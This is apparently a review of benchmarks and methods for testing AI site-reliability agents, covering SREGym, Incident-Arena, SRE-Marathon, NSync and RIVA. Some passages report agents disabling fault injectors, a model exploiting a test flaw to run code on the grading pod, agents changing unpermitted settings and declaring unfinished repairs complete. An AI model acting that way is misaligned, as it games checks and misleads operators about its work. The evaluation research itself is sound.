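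Daily comparison also covers only conditions that have occurred. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends that engineers check a twin by setting tolerances in advance, running the same test on the twin and the network at the same time, and comparing the distributions of the results. They should also decide beforehand which runs to exclude as failed, such as those with an unreachable server. Excluding such runs is reasonable for measuring ordinary delays, but a repair agent starts work when these failures occur, so a twin for testing recovery needs paired runs with deliberate faults.

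Another step is *shadow mode*, in which the agent receives live measurements but nobody carries out its actions. Engineers can see whether its proposals look sensible, but not whether they would have worked, because the system responds to the existing controller, as in a recorded trace. To find that out, they have to let the agent act on a small part of the system.

When a value is uncertain, engineers can verify the agent over a range of values instead of a single estimate. For example, with the delays in *InferScale*, an autoscaler that decides every 15 seconds should recover whether new capacity arrives after four, five or six decisions. A wider range protects better against unrepresentative measurements, but makes the proof harder and may rule out policies that work well at typical delays.

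Tests can't cover every condition, so the system also needs to detect when it is outside the tested conditions. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) presents a monitor that detects differences between a digital twin and the live network. In its tests, however, the "live" network was the same simulator as the twin, with a different transmit power for the neighbouring cells. This makes it clear what the monitor responded to, but a real network can differ from its twin in many other ways.

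A simple safeguard for a verified policy is to check whether the current measurements lie inside the range that the proof covers. If they don't, a conventional controller can take over. But faults tend to push measurements out of the ordinary range. The Aurora proofs that all three solvers completed covered only the middle 70% of each measurement, so a strict check would often switch the policy off just when conditions became difficult.

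Some assumptions can fail while the measurements still look normal, so Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring each important assumption as well. If a proof relies on pods starting within 90 seconds, a pod that takes 100 seconds should trigger a warning even if users are still getting fast responses.

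## Fault-injection trials with one incident at a time

Fault-injection trials avoid some of the errors of simulators and digital twins by testing the agent on running software. Researchers start an application on a live cluster, send it artificial user traffic and break something, for example by changing a port number. The agent then has a fixed time to investigate and make changes. When it reports that it is done, an oracle checks the system. In the simplest form, each trial starts from a healthy system and has one incident, so nothing left over from one repair can affect the next.

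### Early benchmarks and the restart loop

ITBench and Microsoft's AIOpsLab both test agents on one injected incident at a time. AIOpsLab splits each incident into four tasks (noticing the failure, locating it, explaining its cause and mitigating it) and scores them separately. Clark and colleagues object that a real incident is one continuous process, in which early evidence and actions shape later decisions.

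Both benchmarks also accept weak evidence of recovery. As Fu, Drabla and colleagues explain in *Incident-Arena* (2026), AIOpsLab passes a mitigation if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes one if the alert has cleared. This is why the restart loop from the first section passes 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems. A similar score on those problems doesn't show whether an agent understood the faults or just restarted components.

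Researchers can look for such weaknesses by checking how the oracle grades simple scripts before they test any agent. Fu and colleagues ran two scripts on each of their 20 tasks. The one that applied the correct repair always passed, and the one that did nothing always failed. A do-nothing script might not have exposed the problem in ITBench, though, because the restart loop takes action. A script that blindly restarts everything would be a useful third check.

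An agent may also be able to end a failure by disabling the fault injector. According to Clark and colleagues, the injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as recognisable pods that an agent can find and disable. Six ITBench scenarios use Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms such as dropped packets without an underlying defect, so the only "repair" is to stop the tool. In ITBench-AA, a later version that tests diagnosis on recorded evidence, an agent loses points if it names the Chaos Mesh controller alongside the real cause, according to a post on Hugging Face.

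### How SREGym sets a problem

SREGym, which Clark and colleagues released in May 2026, has 90 problems. They took 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench, wrote 43 with similar failures, and added 13 with failures of kinds missing from the older benchmarks. The injectors create real defects, such as a wrong port, a bug in the application's code or a disk that returns errors, and a proxy hides them from the agent.

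Hiding the test equipment is a sensible precaution. Fu and colleagues report that in an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 exploited a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the pod that graded its work.

An agent in SREGym can query metrics, logs and records of individual requests, and can run commands through kubectl, Kubernetes' command-line tool. It has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis, repair the system without being told whether the diagnosis was right, and declare that it has finished.

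Real clusters constantly have minor disturbances, so SREGym can add *noise*, meaning short disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and end on their own, such as a pod restarting or the network dropping some packets. In the noisy trials, two disturbances started every five minutes and lasted two minutes each.

The diagnosis and the repair are graded separately. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes/no questions, with the true cause provided. Three questions cover whether the agent found the right component, three whether it described the right defect, and three whether it blamed too much or too little. A diagnosis needs seven favourable answers to pass, so it fails if all three answers in any group are unfavourable. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's judgement matched a human expert's on 95.

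For the repair, a program checks users' requests, the application's processes and the cluster itself.

### A retry storm

Some of the 13 new problems are metastable failures, in which an overload continues after its trigger is gone. The cause is hard to find because nothing crashes.

One of these problems affects a hotel-booking application. The injector sets the services to time out calls after 50 milliseconds and retry them up to 30 times. It raises the load to 3,000 requests per second, then briefly stresses the processors.

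Suppose a service can normally answer 5,000 calls per second and the stress reduces this to 2,000. Calls start to wait longer than 50 milliseconds, so the callers give up and send them again. With 30 retries, one call can become 31, and 3,000 calls per second can become 93,000. When the stress ends, the service can answer 5,000 calls per second again, but it spends its time on calls whose senders have stopped waiting. Those senders keep retrying, so the service never catches up.

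Each metastable problem in SREGym pairs a bad application setting with a tight limit on resources such as processor time. The limit produces no error message, so an agent can find it only by inspecting the deployment's settings. Clark and colleagues consider the repair complete when the agent has dealt with both the setting and the limit and restarted the application, which clears the accumulated work. The restart that ITBench's oracle wrongly accepts as a repair is therefore part of the correct repair here.

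In another problem of this kind, a bad setting makes the services spend too much time reclaiming unused memory. One agent noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was delaying packets by 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, but the agent proposed changes to it and never looked at the memory setting.

### Success rates and the effect of noise

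Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem, which gives 270 runs per row of the table.

| Agent and model | Noise | Correct diagnosis (%) | Successful mitigation (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5 | 78.5 | 54.8 |
| | Yes | 51.5 | 61.1 | 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4 | 40.4 | 27.4 |
| | Yes | 38.1 | 41.9 | 26.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6 | 75.6 | 60.7 |
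| | Yes | 62.6 | 76.3 | 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0 | 63.7 | 53.3 |
| | Yes | 59.3 | 61.9 | 45.9 |

These figures come from the current version of the paper. In their May preprint, Clark and colleagues reported a mitigation rate of 60.6% for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 without noise, but the results by problem type in the same preprint average 40.4%, the figure in the table.

Claude Code was best end to end (diagnosing and mitigating the failure in the same run). Stratus with Sonnet had the highest mitigation rate, which Clark and colleagues attribute to Stratus's ability to undo a failed attempt and try again.

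Noise reduced the diagnosis rate for every agent, by about ten points for all but the weakest. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the front end of an online shop had lost the address of the shopping-cart service. Stratus found that another service had a low memory limit and raised it, which left the cart broken. In other runs, agents found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it did not fit their existing explanation.

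Clark and colleagues conclude that mitigation is more robust to noise than diagnosis, which is true of three of the four agent-model pairs. The exception is Stratus with Sonnet, where mitigation fell by 17.4 points, more than diagnosis did. It often ran out of time in the noisy trials.

### The fall on new kinds of failure

Claude Code's end-to-end success rate was 60.8% on the problems from older benchmarks, almost the same as its overall rate of 60.7%, but 28.2% on the 13 new kinds of failure. The corresponding rates were 63.7% and 17.9% for Stratus with Sonnet, and 57.8% and 15.4% for Codex.

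Claude Code got worse only at diagnosis. Its diagnosis rate fell from 74.5% to 38.5%, while its mitigation rate rose slightly, from 71.6% to 74.4%. The other two agents got worse at both. Their mitigation rates on the new failures fell from 83.3% to 59.0% for Stratus with Sonnet and from 66.7% to 41.0% for Codex.

In the disk problem, a faulty disk intermittently returns errors when databases try to read their files. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each attempted the problem three times without noise, and none of the nine diagnoses received more than two favourable answers out of nine. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application. None suggested checking the disk, a standard step for an engineer who sees read errors.

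These rates are rough because each comes from only 39 runs, three on each of 13 problems. Claude Code succeeded in 11 runs (28.2%) without noise and 19 (48.7%) with it. The noise is unlikely to have helped, so chance probably explains much of the rise, and the true size of the fall is uncertain too.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Separate oracles make it possible to estimate how often an agent ends a failure after misunderstanding it. Without noise, Claude Code's diagnosis was right in 72.6% of runs. Mitigation succeeded in 83.6% of those runs and in 54.1% of the rest:

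right diagnosis and successful mitigation: 0.726 × 0.836 ≈ 0.607

wrong diagnosis and successful mitigation: 0.274 × 0.541 ≈ 0.148

share of successes that followed a wrong diagnosis: 0.148 / (0.607 + 0.148) ≈ 0.196

Claude Code's diagnosis was wrong in 40 of the 204 runs where it successfully mitigated the failure, or about 20%. The share was 16% for Codex, 30% for Stratus with Sonnet and 32% for Stratus with Kimi. On the 13 new kinds of failure, 18 of Claude Code's 29 successful mitigations followed a wrong diagnosis.

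Some of these agents did identify the fault eventually. They submit the diagnosis before they start the repair, and a failed repair attempt can lead them to a different explanation. Stratus with Sonnet made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a right one. The judge also makes mistakes. If it is wrong as often as it disagreed with the human expert, 13 or 14 of its 270 verdicts on Claude Code are wrong.

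But Clark and colleagues also saw agents match a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy that happened to work. The service then runs again, but the operators have a false account of why it failed. If they rely on that account to prevent the next outage, they may change the wrong thing.

### What the oracles accept as recovery

ITBench applies only the alert test, the weakest of the four tests of recovery. AIOpsLab checks that services are up, which is not quite the service test, because a service can be up and still reject users' requests.

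SREGym applies the service test and also requires the injected fault to be gone, which is part of the restoration test. If its oracle works as described, it would fail an agent that sends callers straight to the pods and leaves port 9999 in the service's record. But Clark and colleagues don't describe any check that the rest of the configuration matches its state before the fault. In the shopping-cart problem, an agent that unnecessarily raised the memory limit and then restored the missing address would therefore probably pass without undoing the first change.

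The metastable problems raise a more serious doubt. The agents almost never discovered the resource limit, but they sometimes ended the failure by correcting the application's setting and restarting the services. Clark and colleagues describe these runs as mitigations. If the oracle passed them, one of the two injected faults was probably still present and could contribute to another overload.

Incident-Arena goes further than SREGym. Fu and colleagues use two checks, or gates, and a repair must pass both:

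- The *outcome gate* measures speed, errors and completed requests for three minutes after the agent has stopped, while traffic continues.
- The *safety gate* restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only permitted settings and that protected data is intact.

The service recovered well enough to pass the outcome gate in 2,129 of 3,000 runs, but in 990 of those, nearly half, the repair failed the safety gate. One task involved a badly sized pool of database connections. The service recovered in all 150 runs of that task, so an oracle that measured only the service would have given a perfect score, but 135 of the runs failed the safety gate.

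The exact share is uncertain because this breakdown implies 1,861 failed runs, while another part of the paper lists 1,948. The agents also could not see the checks, so some may have broken a limit they had no way of knowing about. Even so, many of the failures would matter to an operator. In 448 of them, the agent changed a setting it was not permitted to change, most often in a different part of the system from the fault. In 782, the change was in effect when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. These two groups can overlap.

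| Benchmark | A repair passes if | Tests of recovery covered |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench | The alert has cleared | Alert |
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up | Part of the service test |
| SREGym | The injected fault is gone and the system is healthy | Service, and part of restoration |
| Incident-Arena | The service recovers under traffic, the repair lasts, and permitted limits and protected data are intact | Service and specification, and part of restoration |

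Incident-Arena still does not apply the full restoration test. An agent may leave a permitted setting at a new value, as long as that value stays within bounds and the service works.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each. The benchmark repeats its checks under sustained load and after a restart.

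### Results with newer models

SREGym's published results are for models from early 2026, including a March version of GPT-5.4. Clark and colleagues report that two companies have since published SREGym results for their own products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0. The benchmark is open source, so its problems may be in newer models' training data.

Incident-Arena (October 2026) tests more recent models. Across all reasoning-length settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest pass rate of the ten models, at 26%. Comparing these percentages with SREGym's would not show whether agents have improved, because the tasks and oracles differ.

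The newer agents usually started well, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 59% of those runs passed. Some agents declared success while a backlog of work was still clearing or while duplicate records from the fault remained. Others kept making changes and undid a good repair, for example by raising the size of a connection pool above its safe maximum. The pass rate was 70% when the agent made no further changes after completing the repair, compared with 53% when it did.

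Twelve of the 20 tasks contain more than one fault. The agent made only part of the reference repair in 595 runs of these tasks. It declared the work complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Longer reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per run more than doubled. The uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no improvement.

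Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 led ITBench-AA, which tests only diagnosis, with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with about 46%. The benchmark penalises naming extra suspects, so a longer investigation can lower a score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns.

Neither SREGym nor Incident-Arena reports how engineers perform on the same problems, so it is hard to say whether 59% is poor. Fu and colleagues cite a comparison from the neighbouring field of database repair, where human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios in DBA-Bench and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

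### How much a clean record would prove

No agent has come close to a perfect record, but suppose that one passed all 270 runs of SREGym. If the runs were independent and each had the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)²⁷⁰. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁷⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/270) ≈ 0.011.

A clean record would therefore still be compatible with a failure rate of 1.1%. For an operator with 20 incidents a week, that is about 11 failed repairs a year.

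The runs are not independent, however, because SREGym repeats each problem three times. An agent that knows how to correct a wrong port will probably do so every time, so the second and third runs add less information than a new problem would. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* the number of repeats per problem, and ρ (rho) the correlation between two runs of the same problem. For a clean record on SREGym, it gives:

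| Correlation between repeats | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 135 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 90 | 3.3% |

Incident-Arena's results show how strong this effect can be. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its 300 runs. If every run had the same chance of success, it would pass three consecutive attempts at a task about 21% of the time (0.59³). Fu and colleagues calculate a rate of 41% from its results on each task. Astra passed every run of three tasks and no run of four others, so another attempt at any of those seven would have revealed little.

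Fu and colleagues resampled whole tasks, which keeps the repeats together, and obtained a 95% interval from 43% to 74% around the overall score of 59%. If all 300 runs were independent, the interval would be narrower, from about 53% to 65%. The wider interval is about what 38 independent runs would give. Astra's five-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5, whose interval is 39% to 69%, does not show which is better.

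Operators who want a tighter limit should therefore add new problems before repeating old ones. Repeats are still useful for checking whether an agent handles the same fault consistently.

All these limits assume that future incidents resemble the test problems. Clark and colleagues chose their 90 problems by hand, and these cover about 2.5% of the 3,623 combinations of fault and component that SREGym can create. SREGym's largest application has 40 services, whereas large companies run thousands.

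## Trials with continuous, overlapping faults

Claude Code diagnosed and mitigated about 61% of the incidents in SREGym, where each trial came with an instruction to deal with an incident. An agent that runs continuously gets no such instruction and has to notice from the alerts that something is wrong. A second fault may appear before it has finished with the first, and the system it has to understand now includes its own earlier changes.

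Unrelated errors mislead engineers as well as agents. In *Dear researchers*, the reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) describes an outage at the social network Bluesky. One of its engineers saw heavy packet loss between a cloud provider and Bluesky's data centre, and wrote on the status page that an outside company was to blame. The real cause was a new internal service that opened 15,000 to 20,000 connections for a single request. The engineers ended the outage before they knew this, by spreading connections over many local addresses. Bluesky ran with this temporary workaround until they had fixed the cause.

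*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's scale of autonomy for operations agents. An agent at the top level has to watch the effects of its own changes, try something else if they don't help, and continue until the system is stable again. If a trial ends after one repair, it tests only part of this.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *SRE-Marathon* to test agents in sustained operation. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Each run injects about sixty faults into a live Kubernetes application over an hour, then continues for half an hour without new ones. The rate of injection roughly quadruples over the hour. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it. On average, about six faults are active at once, with up to 11 at the peak. The three test applications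 have 11, 20 and 41 services.

The benchmark's mix of faults follows *How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), which found that bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5% of the severe incidents it studied at a large cloud service. Many of the faults therefore arrive as ordinary software updates. The benchmark's researchers wrote plausible changes that contain a mistake, checked that they pass the service's own tests, and released them through the normal pipeline. One update adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. Another sends traffic to a new port while the receiving service still listens on the old one. An agent can roll back or correct such an update.

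The benchmark calls the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds. At each call, the agent receives all the alerts so far and a folder with its own notes. It can read logs, metrics and source code, restart or roll back services, change settings and patch code. Nobody tells it which alerts come from the same fault, and depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

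### How the score works

A program scores each run afterwards from recordings of the system and of the agent's reports and actions. For each fault, it checks three stages:

- *Correlated* (a): one of the agent's reported incidents contains an alert that the fault could have caused. Each incident can count for only one fault, so an agent gains little by putting every alert into one incident.
- *Located* (b): the agent named exactly the right service and the right artifact, such as the faulty setting or piece of code.
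- *Repaired* (c): the agent changed an affected service, and the fault's symptom disappeared and stayed away until the benchmark removed the fault.

Each variable is 1 if the fault passes that stage and 0 otherwise. With *n* faults, the score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/n) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3,

where *d* is 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret, and 0 if it did not. The products make each stage count only if the fault also passed the stages before it. Suppose a run has four faults:

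| Fault | a | b | c | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handled fully | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlated and located | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Only correlated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only located | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to 2, so the score is 100 × 2/4 = 50. Attempting one forbidden operation would halve the score to 25, even if the benchmark blocked the operation.

An agent that correlated and located every fault but repaired none would score 67, while one that silently repaired every fault would score 0. The repair rate is therefore a better measure of recovery than the total score. It is lenient, though, because a restart counts as a repair if it suppresses the symptom for the few minutes until the benchmark removes the fault. This makes the check more like the service test than the restoration test. If the symptom never appeared, the program requires evidence that the agent corrected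 the faulty artifact.

### Good grouping, almost no repairs

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. One of them, Runbook, uses no language model and follows a fixed table that prescribes, for example, a rollback for error alerts and a restart for crashed pods. They ran each of the other nine with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Keep-agent groups alerts by hand-written rules, then asks the model once per call for causes and repairs. RAG uses the same prompt but leaves the grouping to the model. ReAct lets the model choose its own tool calls in a loop, and ORBIT adds a detailed record of open incidents. OpsMem is a diagnosis method to which the researchers added a simple way to carry out repairs.

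The table gives ten of the 19 results, each an average over one run per application. The user impact column shows failed and slow requests as a percentage of those in a run where no agent acted, so a value above 100% means users were worse off with the agent.

| Method and model | Correlated (%) | Located (%) | Repaired (%) | User impact (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi | 77.5 | 49.1 | 1.7 | 92.1 | 41.3 |
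| Runbook | 65.8 | 36.4 | 2.4 | 111.0 | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, Luna | 65.6 | 31.3 | 1.7 | 84.5 | 31.3 |
| ORBIT, Kimi | 76.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 25.6 |
| ReAct, Kimi | 69.4 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 86.9 | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi | 42.6 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 150.5 | 23.5 |
| Codex, Luna | 50.2 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 85.6 | 20.4 |
| OpsMem, Kimi | 58.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 124.3 | 19.8 |
| Claude Code, Luna | 40.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 14.3 |
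| Codex, Kimi | 23.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 131.7 | 8.1 |

The method without a language model had the highest repair rate, 2.4%, or about four of the roughly 175 faults in three runs. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, once with Kimi and twice with Luna.

Much of Keep-agent's lead comes from its grouping rules. RAG differs only in that the model does the grouping. With Kimi, RAG scored 23.5 and Keep-agent scored 41.3. With Luna, RAG scored 8.2 and Keep-agent scored 31.3. The researchers wrote both the grouping rules and the 44 rules that raise the alerts, so the grouping may work less well on a system with messier alerts.

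Most of the agents rarely acted. ReAct with Kimi made 46 changes in its three runs, far fewer than the number of faults, and ORBIT made none. As faults accumulated, ReAct's reports rose from about 4 to 36 per call, but it looked up little more information. Keep-agent with Kimi made 69 changes, but 34% of the faults were ones it located and then left alone.

In two runs with the same type of fault, one repair succeeded and the other was late. The fault was a bad image tag, a label that tells Kubernetes to run a wrong or missing version of a program. The fix is to roll back to the previous version.

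In the first run, the fault hit an online shop's checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent found the service and rolled it back at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70 and was still healthy when the benchmark removed the fault at minute 72. In the second run, Claude Code also found the right service, but it first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's safety filter rejected. It started the rollback at minute 52. The benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, so the attempt counted as a failure.

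### Whether users were better off without an agent

SRE-Marathon compares using an agent with doing nothing, which is valuable because a repair rate alone does not show whether the agent caused harm. The benchmark estimates how many user requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. User impact is the number with an agent as a percentage of the number without one, so 300 such requests with an agent and 240 without one give a user impact of 125%.

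With Kimi, five of the nine agents made things worse by this measure: RAG, Codex and OpsMem (shown in the table), COCA (another diagnosis method, at 132.3%) and Claude Code (103.1%). With Luna, only ReAct exceeded 100%, at 100.8%.

These differences are less reliable than they look. ORBIT never changed anything, so its user impact should be 100%, but it was 92.8% with Kimi and 98.6% with Luna. OpsMem with Kimi made only five changes in three runs, yet its user impact was 124.3%. Five bad changes could conceivably cause that increase, but ordinary variation between runs is at least as plausible, since the comparison uses a single recording without an agent. RAG's 150.5% is the most likely to reflect real harm, because almost half of its 68 changes were to services with no active fault. But the same is true of Keep-agent's 69 changes, and its users were slightly better off than with no agent.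 Several recordings without an agent would show how much the measure varies by chance.

The comparison also favours inaction. In SRE-Marathon, a fault disappears within 12 minutes even if nobody touches it. A wrong port on a real cluster stays wrong until someone corrects it, and *How to Fight Production Incidents* reports that many severe incidents last a long time. An agent that takes 15 minutes to find the right repair would be useful on a real cluster, but gets no credit for the repair in SRE-Marathon.

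### How much the schedule explains

The agent gets two to six calls during a fault that lasts four to twelve minutes. Most alerts fire only after a problem has lasted a minute, and the next call may be almost two minutes after that. If the repair then takes five minutes to work, as the checkout rollback may have done, even an agent that chose the right action immediately would need six to eight minutes. If fault lifetimes were spread evenly between four and twelve minutes, a quarter to a half of the faults would have ended by then. Restarts may work faster, but corrected code takes longer because the agent has to build and release it.

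Real agents are slower than that. In the trials by Clark and colleagues, Claude Code took 702 seconds on average to mitigate a single incident, nearly as long as the longest faults in SRE-Marathon last. Stratus with Kimi K2.5, one of the two models in SRE-Marathon, averaged 1,349 seconds. Both averages count runs that timed out as 1,800 seconds. Many repairs that succeed in SREGym would therefore come too late in SRE-Marathon.

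Tian and colleagues conclude that agents usually reach the right service but apply a remedy that doesn't work. ReAct with Kimi made 44 of its 46 changes to services whose fault it never repaired. But Claude Code's late rollback would also be counted this way, so such counts do not distinguish wrong remedies from slow ones.

Runs with a lighter load better show what the same agent can do. The researchers gave ReAct with Kimi five or ten faults and left them all in place until the run ended.

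| Faults per run | Correlated (%) | Located (%) | Repaired (%) | Handled fully (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, left in place | 80.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 38.9 |
| 10, left in place | 72.8 | 28.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 34.8 |
| About 60, removed after 4–12 minutes | 69.4 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 25.4 |

ReAct repaired half of the faults in the short runs with five faults, so its near-zero repair rate in the full runs does not mean that it can't repair anything. Its ability to group alerts hardly changed with the load. The short runs also differ from the full ones in the time between calls, the benchmark version and the choice of faults, and Tian and colleagues don't treat them as a controlled comparison.

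The fall from 50.0% to 18.3% is more informative, because the benchmark removed no faults early in either set of short runs. It suggests that overlap itself makes repair harder. Some of the fall could still come from harder faults, since scores vary a lot between schedules. On one application, ReAct with Kimi scored 7.3, 17.0 and 20.1 on three different full-length schedules. The further fall to 0.6% reflects both heavier overlap and the time limit, and it is not possible to tell from the data how much each contributes.

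The full runs are therefore evidence that these agents can't repair many overlapping faults within minutes, but not of the share of incidents an agent would eventually resolve on a real service. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each takes an engineer about six hours, including follow-up work. Sixty faults an hour is 360 times that rate, although many of the benchmark's faults would be too minor to count as incidents at Google. Tian and colleagues say they chose the load to stress the agents, not to represent a typical hour.

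The choice of models also limits the results. Neither Kimi K2.5 nor Luna is among the most capable models, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Luna as the lowest-cost member of its family. Codex scored 8.1 with Kimi and 20.4 with Luna, so the model can matter a great deal. The researchers kept the budget below $8 per run, but average costs never exceeded $4.45, so the budget was probably not the main constraint. The limit of 110 seconds per call is tighter. Google's read-only alert agents get about two minutes just to collect evidence, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. A stronger model might choose the right remedy sooner, or it might spend more of its 110 seconds thinking.

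Two more sets of runs would help separate the causes. One would inject the same sixty faults at the same pace but leave each in place until the agent repaired it, and record how long that took. The other would keep the short lifetimes but inject one fault at a time.

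## Trials with outdated files, faulty tools and mistaken reports

An agent can carry out a repair correctly and still leave the system in the wrong state because it relied on false information. The file of declared settings may be out of date, or a monitoring tool may be broken. A user may report a fault that doesn't exist, and an attacker may have written part of a log. Sometimes the right response is to change nothing, but many benchmarks never test for that. For example, a script that does nothing fails all 20 tasks in Incident-Arena, so leaving the system alone is never the right response there.

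### Changes that never reached the file

Many operators declare their cloud resources in files for Terraform, a tool that changes the resources to match the files. Engineers also change resources directly, through a web console or a command line. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives three common reasons, drawn from interviews at a major cloud provider: to end an incident quickly, to try out settings to improve performance, or to switch on extra logging to trace a bug. If nobody copies such a change into the files, Terraform's next run can undo it.

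Yang and colleagues built NSync to update the files instead. Every change to a cloud, whichever tool makes it, ends in a call to the provider's programming interface, and providers log these calls. NSync discards calls that only read information, along with repeated attempts. A language model then labels each remaining call as create, delete, update, attach or detach, and fixed rules reduce the labelled calls to their lasting effect:

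| Calls in the log | What NSync keeps |
|---|---|
| Create server A, update A twice | Create A |
| Update server B, delete B | Delete B |
| Attach disk C to A, detach it, attach it again | Attach C to A |
| Update firewall rule D | Update D |

The rules don't rely on the order of the calls, because cloud logs sometimes list them out of order.

Next, a language-model agent edits the files. It can't test an edit by applying it, since that would change the live system. Instead, it uses a read-only tool that lists the resources that still differ from the files, and keeps editing until the list is empty. Terraform's own preview is a poor substitute because it treats the files as correct and lists the manual changes as differences to undo. A comparison agent with the same model and only general-purpose tools relied on this preview. It sometimes concluded that it should fix the drift by applying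 the old files, which would have undone the engineers' work.

The trial covered 372 cases in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. Most of the changes came from Amazon's guides to routine cloud operations. The researchers applied each change from a separate workspace, then gave the agent the old files and the call log. The agent's edit to the files passed if Terraform would then make no changes other than registering the new resources as its own.

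| | Comparison agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| Correct in at least one of three attempts | 71% | 97% |
| Tokens per case | 690,000 | 470,000 |

The single-attempt figure is the safer guide for operators, who may not know which of three edits is right.

NSync treats every change it finds as intended. If an engineer opened a database to the Internet to test a connection during an outage and forgot to close it, NSync would add the opening to the files, and Terraform would then restore it whenever somebody closed it by hand. Cornetto's specifications have a similar weakness, since they treat whatever a healthy network does as intended. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted drift to future work. This will probably require more than the list of changes, which doesn't show whether a change was meant to last. Who made a change and when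 could be useful clues, but NSync removes timestamps and treats account details as noise.

A better test would give the agent the same drift with different histories. In one version, a ticket shows that the open port was permanently approved, so the agent should update the file. In another, the approval expired last week, so the agent should close the port. In a third, there is no record of approval, so the agent should ask. An agent that always trusts the live system would pass only the first version, and one that always trusts the file would pass only the second.

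### Monitoring tools that return wrong answers

If a tool returns an empty log, the service may have had nothing to record, or the tool may be broken. A tool can also return a wrong result that looks normal. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that pings a server at an address stored in a list. If another machine now has that address, it replies and the agent concludes that the server is working.

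RIVA divides the checking between two language-model agents. One, the verifier, picks a property from the declared configuration, such as "node 1 is reachable". The other runs a command to test it, then records the command, the result and what the result implies. The verifier may reach a conclusion only when the record holds results from K different tools. With K = 2, the second agent might ping the node and also send it a message.

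Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab's diagnosis tasks with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. To simulate a fault, they made either the log tool or the metrics tool return empty text without an error. The baseline was a single ReAct agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| Agent | All tools work | Log tool faulty | Metrics tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
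| ReAct | 28.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's main claim is that, when a tool is faulty, RIVA raises accuracy from ReAct's 27.3% to 50.0%, averaged over the two faults. But the faults hardly affected ReAct, which scored 28.0% without them, so RIVA had little damage to prevent. RIVA also scored higher with a faulty tool than without one. Abuzakuk and colleagues credit most of its advantage to the division of labour between its two agents, which keeps failed commands from distracting the verifier. That can't be the whole explanation, because RIVA with K = 1 also uses two agents and did no better than ReAct. Requiring a second check seems to help even when every tool works.

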